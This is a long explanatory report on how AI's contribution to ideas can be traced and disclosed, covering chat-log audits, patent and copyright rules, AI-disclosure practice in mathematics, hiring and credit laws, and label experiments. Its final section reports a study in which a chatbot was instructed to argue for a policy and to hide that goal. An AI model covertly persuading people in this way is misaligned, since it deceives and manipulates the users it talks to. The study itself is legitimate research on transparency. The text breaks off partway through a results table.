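Universities have a lighter option, the transparency appendix, which eCampus News' *Transparency appendices may be the next essential AI disclosure practice* recommends for theses, major projects and articles. Writers list the tools they used, give some representative prompts, summarise the replies and explain what they changed or rejected. This tells readers far more than a one-line notice. But writers choose which prompts to include, and may leave out the one that produced their main argument because they have forgotten it or think it unimportant.

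Xexéo notes that disclosure policies rarely specify whether prompts, logs or earlier drafts are available. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 systems for working with AI and found that when a user and a system form an aim together, the system also seldom keeps track of who contributed which part.

### Chat records held by companies and governments

An author can edit a chat transcript before submitting it, but she would find it harder to alter the provider's copy. Outsiders have occasionally obtained chat records without depending on the user to share them. In March 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* reported on the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, after obtaining them through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The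 government said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice he received from officials. The records can't confirm or refute this, because they show his questions but not what he did with the answers.

Courts can make AI providers hand over chat records. In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to the *New York Times* and other publishers suing it over copyright, though the publishers wanted evidence of what ChatGPT reproduces, not of who came up with an idea. A journal editor has no comparable power. Freedom of information laws cover public bodies, and a lawsuit is out of proportion to a disputed sentence in a disclosure statement. In practice the editor has to ask the author, who may have deleted the chat.

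### What a log can leave out

Most ways around an audit need no technical skill. A writer can use a personal account on her phone to ask an AI for a thesis, then do the rest of her work on a laptop that records everything. The laptop's logs would be genuine, but they wouldn't show where the thesis came from.

She could also stage a log by getting her thesis from one chatbot, then presenting it to another as her own and asking for criticism. The second chatbot's provider could confirm the date and wording of that conversation, and an analysis like CoTrace would credit the thesis to her. The auditor could learn the truth only from the first conversation, and has no way of knowing that it exists.

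Honest records also have gaps. If a writer has an AI agent look for evidence, and it reads sixty studies but reports on only fifteen, the chat may not show why it dropped the others. A summary of a long conversation will probably keep the conclusions but leave out where the writer changed direction.

Privacy is another obstacle. A conversation about road charges may contain unpublished data, a colleague's confidential remarks or questions about the writer's health, and removing her name may not keep her anonymous. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, whose authorship had never been public, and it named the right reviewer for 55% of them. The risk is much lower for people who have published little. Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, identified the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know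 at all. But the academics whom journals might audit have often published a great deal, and a model might identify them from what they wrote in a chat log.

People who expect an audit may also censor themselves, as Earp and colleagues feared they would if prompt disclosure were compulsory. Cautious authors would explore ideas in unrecorded chats and use recorded ones only for tidy requests, so the logs would contain the least material from the stage when ideas form.

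Finally, somebody has to read the logs. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, to assess how much two students had relied on AI for an assignment. The assistants said the raw logs took a long time to read or led them to concentrate on the beginning. With CoTrace they worked faster, and they changed their estimate in three of the four cases. For one student, they saw broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one assistant cut the mark to 0 and the other left it at 100. Logs don't show how much help is too much, so an institution would have to decide that before collecting them.

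### What an audit could settle

An audit could still establish some useful facts. If the provider confirms a log, the auditor knows that the conversation is genuine and when it happened. In version A, the auditor could see that the chatbot proposed the road charge, that the writer had not mentioned it earlier in that conversation, and that all four studies in the article came from the chatbot's list. If the writer had declared that she used no AI for ideas or literature searches, the auditor would know that the declaration was false, but not whether the writer had lied.

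An auditor can use a chat log to refute an author's claim that AI was not involved, but rarely to confirm it, because the log covers only the conversations the author handed over. If the author also used a second account, nothing would appear to be missing from the log.

Even a complete log would not show how much the suggestion mattered. Sahni and colleagues recorded 20 people editing images with an AI tool, then asked them to compare the record with their own sense of who contributed what. The record reminded them of exchanges they had forgotten, but similar records could mean different things. A long series of corrections might come from someone pushing the AI towards an idea she already had or from someone exploring a direction the AI had suggested. The road-charge writer might have believed in the charge for years and asked the chatbot for an angle only to see whether it agreed.

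An audit also can't show that she would not have thought of the charge herself. If an auditor put her question to the same chatbot a hundred times and it nearly always proposed a road charge, the log would be more believable, but the auditor would still not know what she would have thought of on her own. An experiment could give the topic to a hundred writers without AI and count how many arrive at the same thesis. That would measure how obvious the thesis is, but she might still have been one of those who missed it.

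The best evidence in her favour would come from outside the log. An email to a friend or a page of notes about road charges, dated before the conversation, would show that she already had the idea. Patent courts look for similar corroboration when an inventor testifies to having had an idea by a certain date. Few people keep dated records of their opinions on traffic, so an honest author will often have no such evidence.

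## How do patent law and mathematics establish who had an idea?

Inventors and mathematicians keep better records of their ideas than people who form opinions on everyday issues such as traffic, because an idea can earn them a patent or a reputation. Both groups argued about who had an idea first long before AI could supply ideas.

### Conception and the inventor's word

In the United States, the inventor is the person who *conceived* the invention. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO)'s *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) follows the courts in defining conception as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A goal or a research plan is not enough. An engineer who wants to keep snow off road-charge cameras has conceived an invention only when she can describe a particular solution so precisely that a skilled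 person could build it without extensive research or experiments.

A leading case concerned AZT, the first approved drug for HIV. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome thought it might work and sent it to the NIH for testing. Rival manufacturers later argued that the NIH scientists were joint inventors. But before the company heard the results, it had drafted a patent application that described how to use the drug against the virus. In 1994 the federal appeals court for patents ruled that, for five of the six patents, the company's scientists had already conceived the invention and the NIH had only confirmed that it worked.

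The draft mattered because courts do not accept an inventor's own account of when she had an idea unless other evidence supports it. Laboratories therefore adopted bound notebooks in which researchers sign and date each entry, and a colleague who is not an inventor reads and signs it. A notebook that nobody else has signed is much weaker evidence, because it is still only the inventor's own account. Judges also consider letters, emails and colleagues' testimony, and weigh all the evidence together.

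The rule guards against bad memory as well as lying. In an 1892 case about barbed wire, the Supreme Court warned that witnesses to old inventions often misremember, especially when an interested party has prompted them. Participants in a study by Zindulka and colleagues confidently claimed a chatbot's ideas as their own a week later, and they would have been unreliable witnesses for the same reason.

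Dates of conception matter less for newer patents. Since March 2013, the United States has generally favoured the first inventor to file, although an inventor can still challenge an earlier filer who took the idea from them. The older rule still governs one of the most valuable disputes in biology, over who first conceived of using the gene-editing system CRISPR in plant and animal cells. The University of California's side relied on a notebook page from March 2012, which the Broad Institute's side disputed. In May 2025, the appeals court sent the case back to the patent board because the board had wrongly required the inventors to know that their idea would work.

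### What the patent office asks about AI

Since 2022 the appeals court has held that only a human being can be an inventor. That left the USPTO to decide how to treat inventions people make with AI's help, and it has given two answers.

Its February 2024 guidance applied the *Pannu* factors, which courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors, to a person working with AI. The factors require each person to have contributed significantly to the invention, in a way that is not trivial compared with the whole, and to have done more than explain what experts already knew. Under the guidance, someone who merely gave an AI system a problem and recognised that its answer was good was not necessarily an inventor, but someone who designed a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be.

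In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew that approach because the *Pannu* factors are for comparing people with one another, and an AI system is not a person. When one person works with AI, the USPTO now asks only whether she conceived the invention under the ordinary test. It compares AI to laboratory equipment and research databases, and accepts that AI may "generate ideas" and still be a tool. Rich and Borella (2025), on the blog Patent Docs, point out that the old and new guidance rest on the same court decisions. They attribute the difference to a change of administration, and expect examiners to be more willing to grant patents.

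Suppose the engineer asks a chatbot how to keep snow off the cameras. The chatbot proposes heating the lens whenever the picture loses contrast, and works out the circuit. She understands the design, builds it and applies for a patent. She started with only a goal and now has a complete idea in her mind, but she got it from the chatbot. If a colleague had told her the same thing, the colleague would be the inventor. Here there is no other person to name, and the USPTO does not explain whether adopting a finished design counts as conceiving it.

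The guidance gives the engineer some support by citing an 1853 Supreme Court decision about the telegraph pioneer Samuel Morse, which allowed inventors to get information from books or conversations with experts. But Morse still had to turn that information into a telegraph. Under the 2024 approach, she would have needed to show a significant contribution of her own.

The engineer does not have to disclose her use of the chatbot in either case. The 2024 guidance created no general duty to report AI use, although applicants already had to reveal facts that would make an invention unpatentable. The 2025 guidance mentions no duty to disclose AI use, and the USPTO presumes that the named inventors are correct. The USPTO tells examiners to reject an application that lists an AI system as an inventor, but they have no reason to ask about the engineer's chats if the application names only her.

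Patent law therefore takes AI's influence into account without requiring anyone to report it. The question of who invented the camera is likely to come up years later, if she sues a competitor for copying it and the competitor argues that she didn't invent it. The competitor would have a strong motive to look for evidence, and a court could order her to hand over her records. The law firm Morgan Lewis accordingly advises companies to document what people contributed (*USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, 2025). A saved chat would be dated evidence that she conceived the invention if her first prompt already described a heater that responds to contrast, but it would help the competitor if she had only complained about snow.

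Copyright registration works almost the other way round. Since March 2023 the US Copyright Office has told applicants to identify AI-generated material in a work, unless the amount is trivial, because it registers only what a human created. Registration doesn't cover ideas, which copyright has never protected. In a January 2025 report, the Office said that using AI to brainstorm or outline should not affect protection for what a person then writes, as long as she does not incorporate the AI's output. The road-charge writer could register version A, where the argument came from the chatbot, without mentioning the chatbot. In version B, where the chatbot wrote up her argument, she would have to declare its text.

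### How mathematicians report AI's help

Mathematicians began to acknowledge AI much more often during 2026, as models became able to prove difficult results. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that the share of new papers doing so rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. In August, 6% of new papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

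Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, checked every new paper in two mathematics subfields during one week in September (De Bie 2026, *On AI statements in mathematics papers*). Of the 152 papers, 53 disclosed AI help with the mathematics, eight disclosed it only for such things as language, typesetting or figures, six stated that the authors had used no AI, and 85 did not mention it. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to *Quanta Magazine*'s *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*. These counts cover different samples, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain, but all of them from August onwards are far above the rates at the two medical journal groups that asked authors directly.

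De Bie also emailed the authors, asking those who had disclosed nothing to add a statement. He received 33 replies. Several authors promised to add a statement, and some refused to name the model they had used. De Bie thinks the count probably still understates AI use.

Mathematicians disagree about what a disclosure statement should contain. De Bie recommends naming the model, the section, theorem or lemma it helped with, and whether it was used for exploration, proof or review. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements. Kretschmer (2026) opens *On AI Disclosures* with his own, which lists the tasks he gave a model, down to finding words when he could remember only their definitions.

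In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes that authors report what AI tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, but normally leave out the product's name. Authors would also get no credit for anything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if they did it by hand, so the origin of a routine lemma would not matter. But evaluators would have to judge what standard tools can do, which changed within months in 2026.

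A proof suits detailed disclosure because it comes in parts. If a paper states "The model proved Lemma 4", a reader can find the lemma and, if the chat survives, check the claim against the log. The road-charge writer can report that the chatbot suggested looking at poorer districts, but she can't point to exactly which lines that suggestion shaped.

### Who signs the proof

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* reserves authorship for people. Thousands of mathematicians have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union endorses it. According to The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, the declaration calls on researchers to disclose AI use fully, take responsibility for what they publish and credit their sources.

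Some mathematicians declined to sign the Declaration because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof deserves authorship. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* answers that the Declaration's support for human authorship is a political position and does not follow from an abstract definition of an author. That seems right, because the journals refuse AI authors over accountability, regardless of how good the proof is.

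The companies have adopted their own conventions. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and in May it was the only author listed on a paper about the unit distance problem, which asks how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) argued that outsiders who prove something with a released model should not have to add OpenAI as an author, because release turns the model into a tool, but that they should still disclose what the model did.

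Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. In one case, Claude was working on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and instead made progress on a related problem. It wrote up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined the work, and Claude and another employee translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. He posted the four-page announcement on his own website and published a Lean proof of 17 million lines the same day.

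In February, four physicists tried another arrangement by listing Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett describe in *What does generative AI mean for science?*. With so many conventions, an author list is a poor guide to who had the idea. A Lean proof doesn't help either, because it shows that the theorem is true but not who thought of the argument.

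The blog Computational Complexity describes a case that any author list would handle badly. A mathematician writes a paper by email with a student, who seems to contribute half of it. She then discovers that the student was mostly pasting her emails into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. The post favors removing the student as an author but calls it strange for the mathematician to sign alone. A disclosure would at least let her explain what happened.

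### Old solutions to open problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Finding them was useful, but the discoveries belonged to the people who wrote the papers. Weil deleted the announcement.

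People found the error quickly because each problem was a definite question and each old paper had a date. Bloom also had a reason to object, since the announcement relied on his list. If a chatbot gave the road-charge writer an argument from a forgotten report, probably nobody would notice, and the report's author might never read her article.

The mathematician Terence Tao started a public record of what AI has contributed to the Erdős problems. It separates problems that AI solved largely by itself from those it solved alongside people. It also lists solutions for which someone later found an earlier proof, and cases where AI only searched the literature or translated a known proof into Lean. An ordinary disclosure statement can describe all of these in the same words, "AI was used".

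Problem 728 asks when one product of factorials divides another. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 produced an argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof. Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, but noted that people had given feedback on a first attempt. People also had to work out what Erdős meant, because his wording was loose. Nobody had found the same result in print, although there were similar results that used similar methods. The problem's entry therefore records what people contributed as well as what AI did. Its claim to novelty is provisional, because someone may still find an older proof, as happened with other problems on the list.

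This kind of checking takes a lot of work, and AI has made more of it necessary. Quanta Magazine reports that in August OpenAI announced ten further advances by a then unreleased model, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. By October, according to Torres (2026) in the newsletter *No. 031*, Tao had set up a site where mathematicians could revise the company's latest write-ups, which had unclear proofs and incomplete citations, among other problems. Earp and colleagues raised the problem of incomplete citations about scholarship generally, but here volunteers are willing to look for the missing sources.

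### Two teams and one model

Priority disputes get stranger when the rivals used the same AI model. Scientific American describes how Ragavan, a researcher, and a team of two, Ananth and Sahai, proved the same result with the same OpenAI model. Ragavan ran it for two hours at a time, checked its progress after each run and redirected it when necessary, then cleaned up its rough draft. Ananth and Sahai used a system built to help models pursue and criticise possible solutions. They stated in their paper that the model had produced the construction and the main ideas of the proof, and that they had refined and verified the work.

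Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper three hours and 18 minutes before Ragavan, but that doesn't show who had the idea first, because both sides credit the model with the core of it. OpenAI's records might show whose session reached the proof earlier, but that would only identify who asked sooner or guided the model better. The case is a precise example of the worry that a chatbot will give a thousand writers the same thesis. Here the overlap was visible within a day because the two papers covered the same subject and openly acknowledged the model's contribution.

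In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) think that mathematicians should give up the "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records, and value understanding and judgement instead. That might be healthier, but mathematicians search for earlier proofs and dispute each other's claims partly because they want to be first. If that wish faded, fewer people might check where ideas came from.

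### Research, policy advice and opinion

People can trace who had an idea in patent law and mathematics because the claims are definite, the records are dated and rivals gain something by challenging the claims. Ordinary research has some of these features. A hypothesis can be as definite as a theorem, and researchers who register a study in advance create a dated record of what they meant to test. Scientists also compete for priority, but over findings, and a rival rarely benefits from proving that a chatbot suggested the question.

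AI's influence is hardest to trace in the early stages of research. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT, found that scientists exploring a field often ask it to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they typically supply the idea themselves and ask the AI to refine or evaluate it. Patent law would ignore much of the first kind of help, because a research direction is not yet a conception. But that help matters most for an influence trigger that covers ideation. A test borrowed from patents would therefore be easier to apply than the draft global standard, but it would miss suggestions that determine which questions scientists ask.

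Other sciences also disclose less than mathematics. Abrishami found in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model. In astronomy, more than half of recent papers show signs of AI help with the writing and only a tiny fraction declare it, according to a study that a journal editor discusses in the blog post *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026). In the editor's experience, those who do declare it understate how much they used.

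Policy advice often leaves dated records, since officials write memos and keep minutes, and freedom of information laws sometimes let outsiders read them. Its recommendations can also be specific, such as an £8 charge between seven and ten in the morning with buses exempt. A delivery company that would have to pay has a motive to challenge the advice. It would probably attack the traffic forecast first, because a bad forecast weakens the recommendation no matter who came up with it, but evidence that officials had copied the plan from a chatbot would help its case.

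An opinion article is the least likely to meet any of these conditions. Economists have argued for charging drivers since at least the 1950s, so the road-charge writer was not the first to have her thesis. The choice of studies, the emphasis on night workers and the order of the objections might be her own. But writers seldom keep dated records of such choices, and no court or colleague will ask her to prove that she made them.

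## What happened when laws made AI's influence on a decision the trigger?

Employers and lenders, unlike opinion writers, keep records of their decisions, and the people they reject have a reason to ask for an explanation. Some lawmakers have therefore based disclosure duties on how much a machine influenced a person's decision. New York City has done this for hiring, and Colorado for a wider range of decisions. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted data protection law as including a similar test.

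### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion and that "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's judgement. The law applies to screening at any stage of hiring, but not to searching a CV database for people who haven't applied, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from DCWP, the city department that enforces the law.

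An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, or how highly it scores them, relative to the group that does best. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law does not require the employer to stop using a tool that does badly, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

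Under the city's definition of "substantially assists or replaces," the law applies if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

Enforcement began in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 Cornell University students that autumn to look for the required documents as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, including 11 employers that had published both. The researchers also emailed the employers, and in 23 of the 26 replies, the employer said the law did not apply to it.

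These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit report might not use a scoring tool, might have decided that the definition does not cover its tool, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is true. The students may also have missed notices that employers send only after someone applies. But the published audits were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8, a common warning sign of discrimination in American employment law. In a companion study, some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

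The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in December 2025, DLA Piper reports. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

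All 32 companies had published audits, so they had already accepted that the law covered them. The comparison is weak evidence about the much larger number of employers that had published nothing. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but such evidence would be hard to find while employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it receives so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about.

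### "A human decided"

An employer can stay outside Local Law 144 by saying that a manager makes the decision and the score is only one consideration. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, wrote that if managers play the predominant role, employers can "properly note that they are not covered".

Such a statement can be sincere even when the score decides nearly every case. Suppose a company gives the interview 40% of the weight, the CV 35% and the software's score 25%, all on a ten-point scale. Interviewers and the recruiters who rate the CVs give almost everyone a 7 or an 8, but the software's scores run from 1 to 10. Between two such candidates, the interview can make a difference of at most 0.4 points in the weighted total and the CV 0.35, while the software can make a difference of 2.25. The candidate whose software score is more than three points higher will always win,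 even if the interviewers and recruiters preferred the other. But because the score has the least weight on paper, the company does not have to audit the tool or tell anyone about it.

*Null Compliance* points out that two employers could use the same tool and only one of them be covered. It recommends applying the law to any system that scores or ranks job seekers, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This would cover some companies that barely look at the score. It would also remove the current test's incentive to rely less on these tools, which the paper accepts is a benefit. But an inspector could tell whether the law applied by looking at the software, without having to work out what a manager was thinking.

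### The SCHUFA ruling

European data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company could easily avoid this rule if it only had to put a person at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case.

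SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

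The court rejected this argument. It gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. It also held that the score itself significantly affected OQ, because the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A score therefore counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In effect, the decision now happens when the score is calculated, before any human is involved.

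The court also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank couldn't because it generally doesn't know how the score was calculated. Under the ruling, such scoring is prohibited unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. The person is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

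The court sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided such an exception, according to the law firm Michalsons. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection regulator extended the court's reasoning to AI. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the regulator compared credit agencies with AI systems that do preparatory work for decisions. Later that month, Austria's highest administrative court applied the ruling to software that predicted unemployed people's chances of finding work. A lower court had accepted that advisers made the final decisions, but the higher court ordered it to examine how far the software determined those decisions. In February 2025, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice held that companies must explain in understandable terms how they actually used a person's data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

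The ruling leaves open how often a lender must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it. The court also relied partly on the score and the loan decision coming from separate companies. The outcome is less clear when a bank calculates its own score and has an employee approve the result, since that bank has the information the customer wants.

### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have applied to any system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision about a person, such as one on a job, a loan or housing. The act defined the term broadly, as a factor that came from an AI system, helped in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. A score that a manager read and ignored could have met that definition.

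Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute its repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

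The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or recommending one of them. Companies must give notice before they use such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what role the tool played. The person can then ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the tool's output.

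In Colorado, human involvement does not automatically exempt a company. The law firm ZwillGen contrasts this with California, where the rules exclude systems if a person meaningfully reviews their output, though it thinks a Colorado company might be exempt if a reviewer independently judged every case. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, asked Colorado for a narrower threshold and pointed to California's wording, which covers only tools that "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making.

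In August the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "materially influences" for comment before a hearing set for 26 October. Both presume influence if the tool scored or classified the person, the decision-maker saw the output before or while deciding, and the outcome was consistent with that output. The company can rebut the presumption, but the two readings differ on what evidence is enough.

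Under one version, the company could show that the decision-maker never saw the output, recorded an independent judgement before seeing it, or applied a fixed rule such as a minimum exam grade. The other version reuses the term "substantial factor" as a narrower test. The company would have to show that a knowledgeable person with decision-making authority independently reviewed substantial other information, and that the outcome was consistent with that information. This second test is much easier to satisfy, because most CVs contain something consistent with rejecting the applicant.

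### The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk decisions

Apart from Article 50's labels, the AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay loans. Companies and public bodies that use a listed system to make decisions about individuals, or to *assist* in making them, must tell the people concerned. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

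Under the Act, listed systems aren't high-risk if they don't materially influence decisions, for instance because they only do preparatory work. But this exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate things like reliability or performance at work. Most tools that score applicants or borrowers therefore remain high-risk, even if a manager says they make the final choice themselves.

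These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to Cooley, a law firm, the EU published amendments on 24 July that took effect three days later. Garrigues, another law firm, reports that the amendments postponed the duties for systems in fields such as employment to 2 December 2027, and for systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, so a lawyer might argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little use before the other duties begin.

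### One manager who follows the score

Suppose a hiring manager decides on 200 applicants after an outside company's software has scored them. She reads each CV and can reject the software's advice, but she follows it 194 times. The table shows how each test would treat her employer if that test applied where she works.

| Test | What brings the tool under the rule | Result for this employer |
|---|---|---|
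| New York City, Local Law 144 | The score is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules them | Not covered if it says that the CV counts at least as much |
| EU data protection law after SCHUFA | The employer "draws strongly" on the score | Probably covered |
| Colorado's 2024 act, now repealed | The score could alter the outcome | Covered, even if she had followed it only half the time |
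| Colorado's 2026 act, with the draft rules | The score is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Presumed covered in the 194 cases, unless it has evidence to the contrary |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The system assists a hiring decision | Covered, however often she follows it |

The manager can agree with the score without being influenced by it. If she would have reached the same conclusion 150 times without seeing the score, it changed her conclusion in about 44 cases. Her employer could estimate this number by hiding the score for a random sample of applicants, but it wouldn't know which applicants the score had affected. The Colorado presumption avoids this problem by making the company produce evidence, which it can easily do if managers record their view before they open the software. The AI Act avoids it because its rules don't depend on how much the score mattered.

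### What carries over to published argument

New York's experience suggests that a duty will apply to few people if they decide for themselves how much AI influenced their decisions. The draft global standard for research carries the same risk, because authors judge whether their own use of AI was "substantive".

Colorado's presumption could be adapted for the road-charge writer. She would have to disclose if a chatbot recommended a thesis, she read the recommendation before settling her argument, and the finished article argues for that thesis. All three are true in version A, where the chatbot supplied the argument. In version B she worked out the argument before the chatbot wrote it up, and a dated outline would prove it. The questions are about events, so she could answer them from her saved chats even if she now believes the idea was hers. The rule would sometimes require disclosure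 from a writer who had favoured road charges for years but had no record of it. She would have to add a sentence to her article, which seems a small burden.

Colorado's list of exclusions would be a poor model for an influence trigger. The law exempts tools used solely to summarise, organise or draft material for administrative review. Suppose a loan officer reads an AI summary that omits the hospital bill explaining why the applicant missed a payment. The summary contains no score or recommendation, so the lender may have nothing to disclose, even though the omission could lead the officer to refuse the loan. The draft rules would count an opinion or characterisation, such as "unreliable payer", but they do not mention omissions. A chatbot influences an article in the same way when it picks four studies out of twelve.

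### Where the comparison breaks

A rejected job or loan applicant may benefit from learning that software scored her, because she can correct her data or ask someone to look again. New York still received very few complaints, perhaps because applicants rarely know about the tool and struggle to report it. A reader of an opinion article has less at stake and no decision to appeal.

The tool is also more stable than a chatbot. A company sells the same scoring software to many employers, and Colorado requires the company to keep a record of each version. An auditor can run thousands of applicants through the software and calculate how it treats each group. A chatbot may answer the road-charge writer's question differently each time, and its influence may be spread over weeks of conversation.

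A hiring decision is a yes or a no, which an inspector can compare with the score. An article's thesis may match the one a chatbot proposed, but its emphasis and the objections it leaves out can't be compared so simply. The hiring manager's 194 agreements also form a pattern, whereas the writer may publish only one article on the subject.

All of these laws apply to decisions about particular people, so they don't cover AI's influence on policies that affect everyone. If the city used software to decide who qualified for a disabled driver's exemption from the road charge, a law like Colorado's would probably require the city to explain the software's role to any driver it turned down. If officials had taken the whole road-charge scheme from a chatbot, none of these laws would require them to tell anyone.

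## What does disclosure do to readers and to those who disclose?

The reader of an opinion article has no decision to appeal, so a disclosure helps her only if it changes how she reads, for instance by making her look for evidence the article leaves out. Researchers have run many experiments on AI labels, but nearly all test a notice about who made the words or pictures.

### Does a label make a message less persuasive?

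In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short message, written by GPT-4o, in favour of a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

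The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label made almost no difference. People who saw it moved 0.1 points more than people who saw no label, with a margin of error of about two points. About 95% of those who saw the label believed that AI was the author, so they had noticed it. The researchers deliberately chose subjects on which few people hold firm views, which gave the label a good chance to matter.

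Readers do judge labelled text more harshly in other ways. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a disclosure that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it. Readers seem able to trust a text less and still accept its conclusion.

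This may explain why some earlier experiments found a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. That experiment asked people what they thought of the arguments, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people's opinions changed.

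The best evidence that disclosure can weaken persuasion comes from a notice that shows people a chatbot's instructions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group got no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

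| What people saw | Shift towards the chatbot's side, out of 100 |
|---|---|
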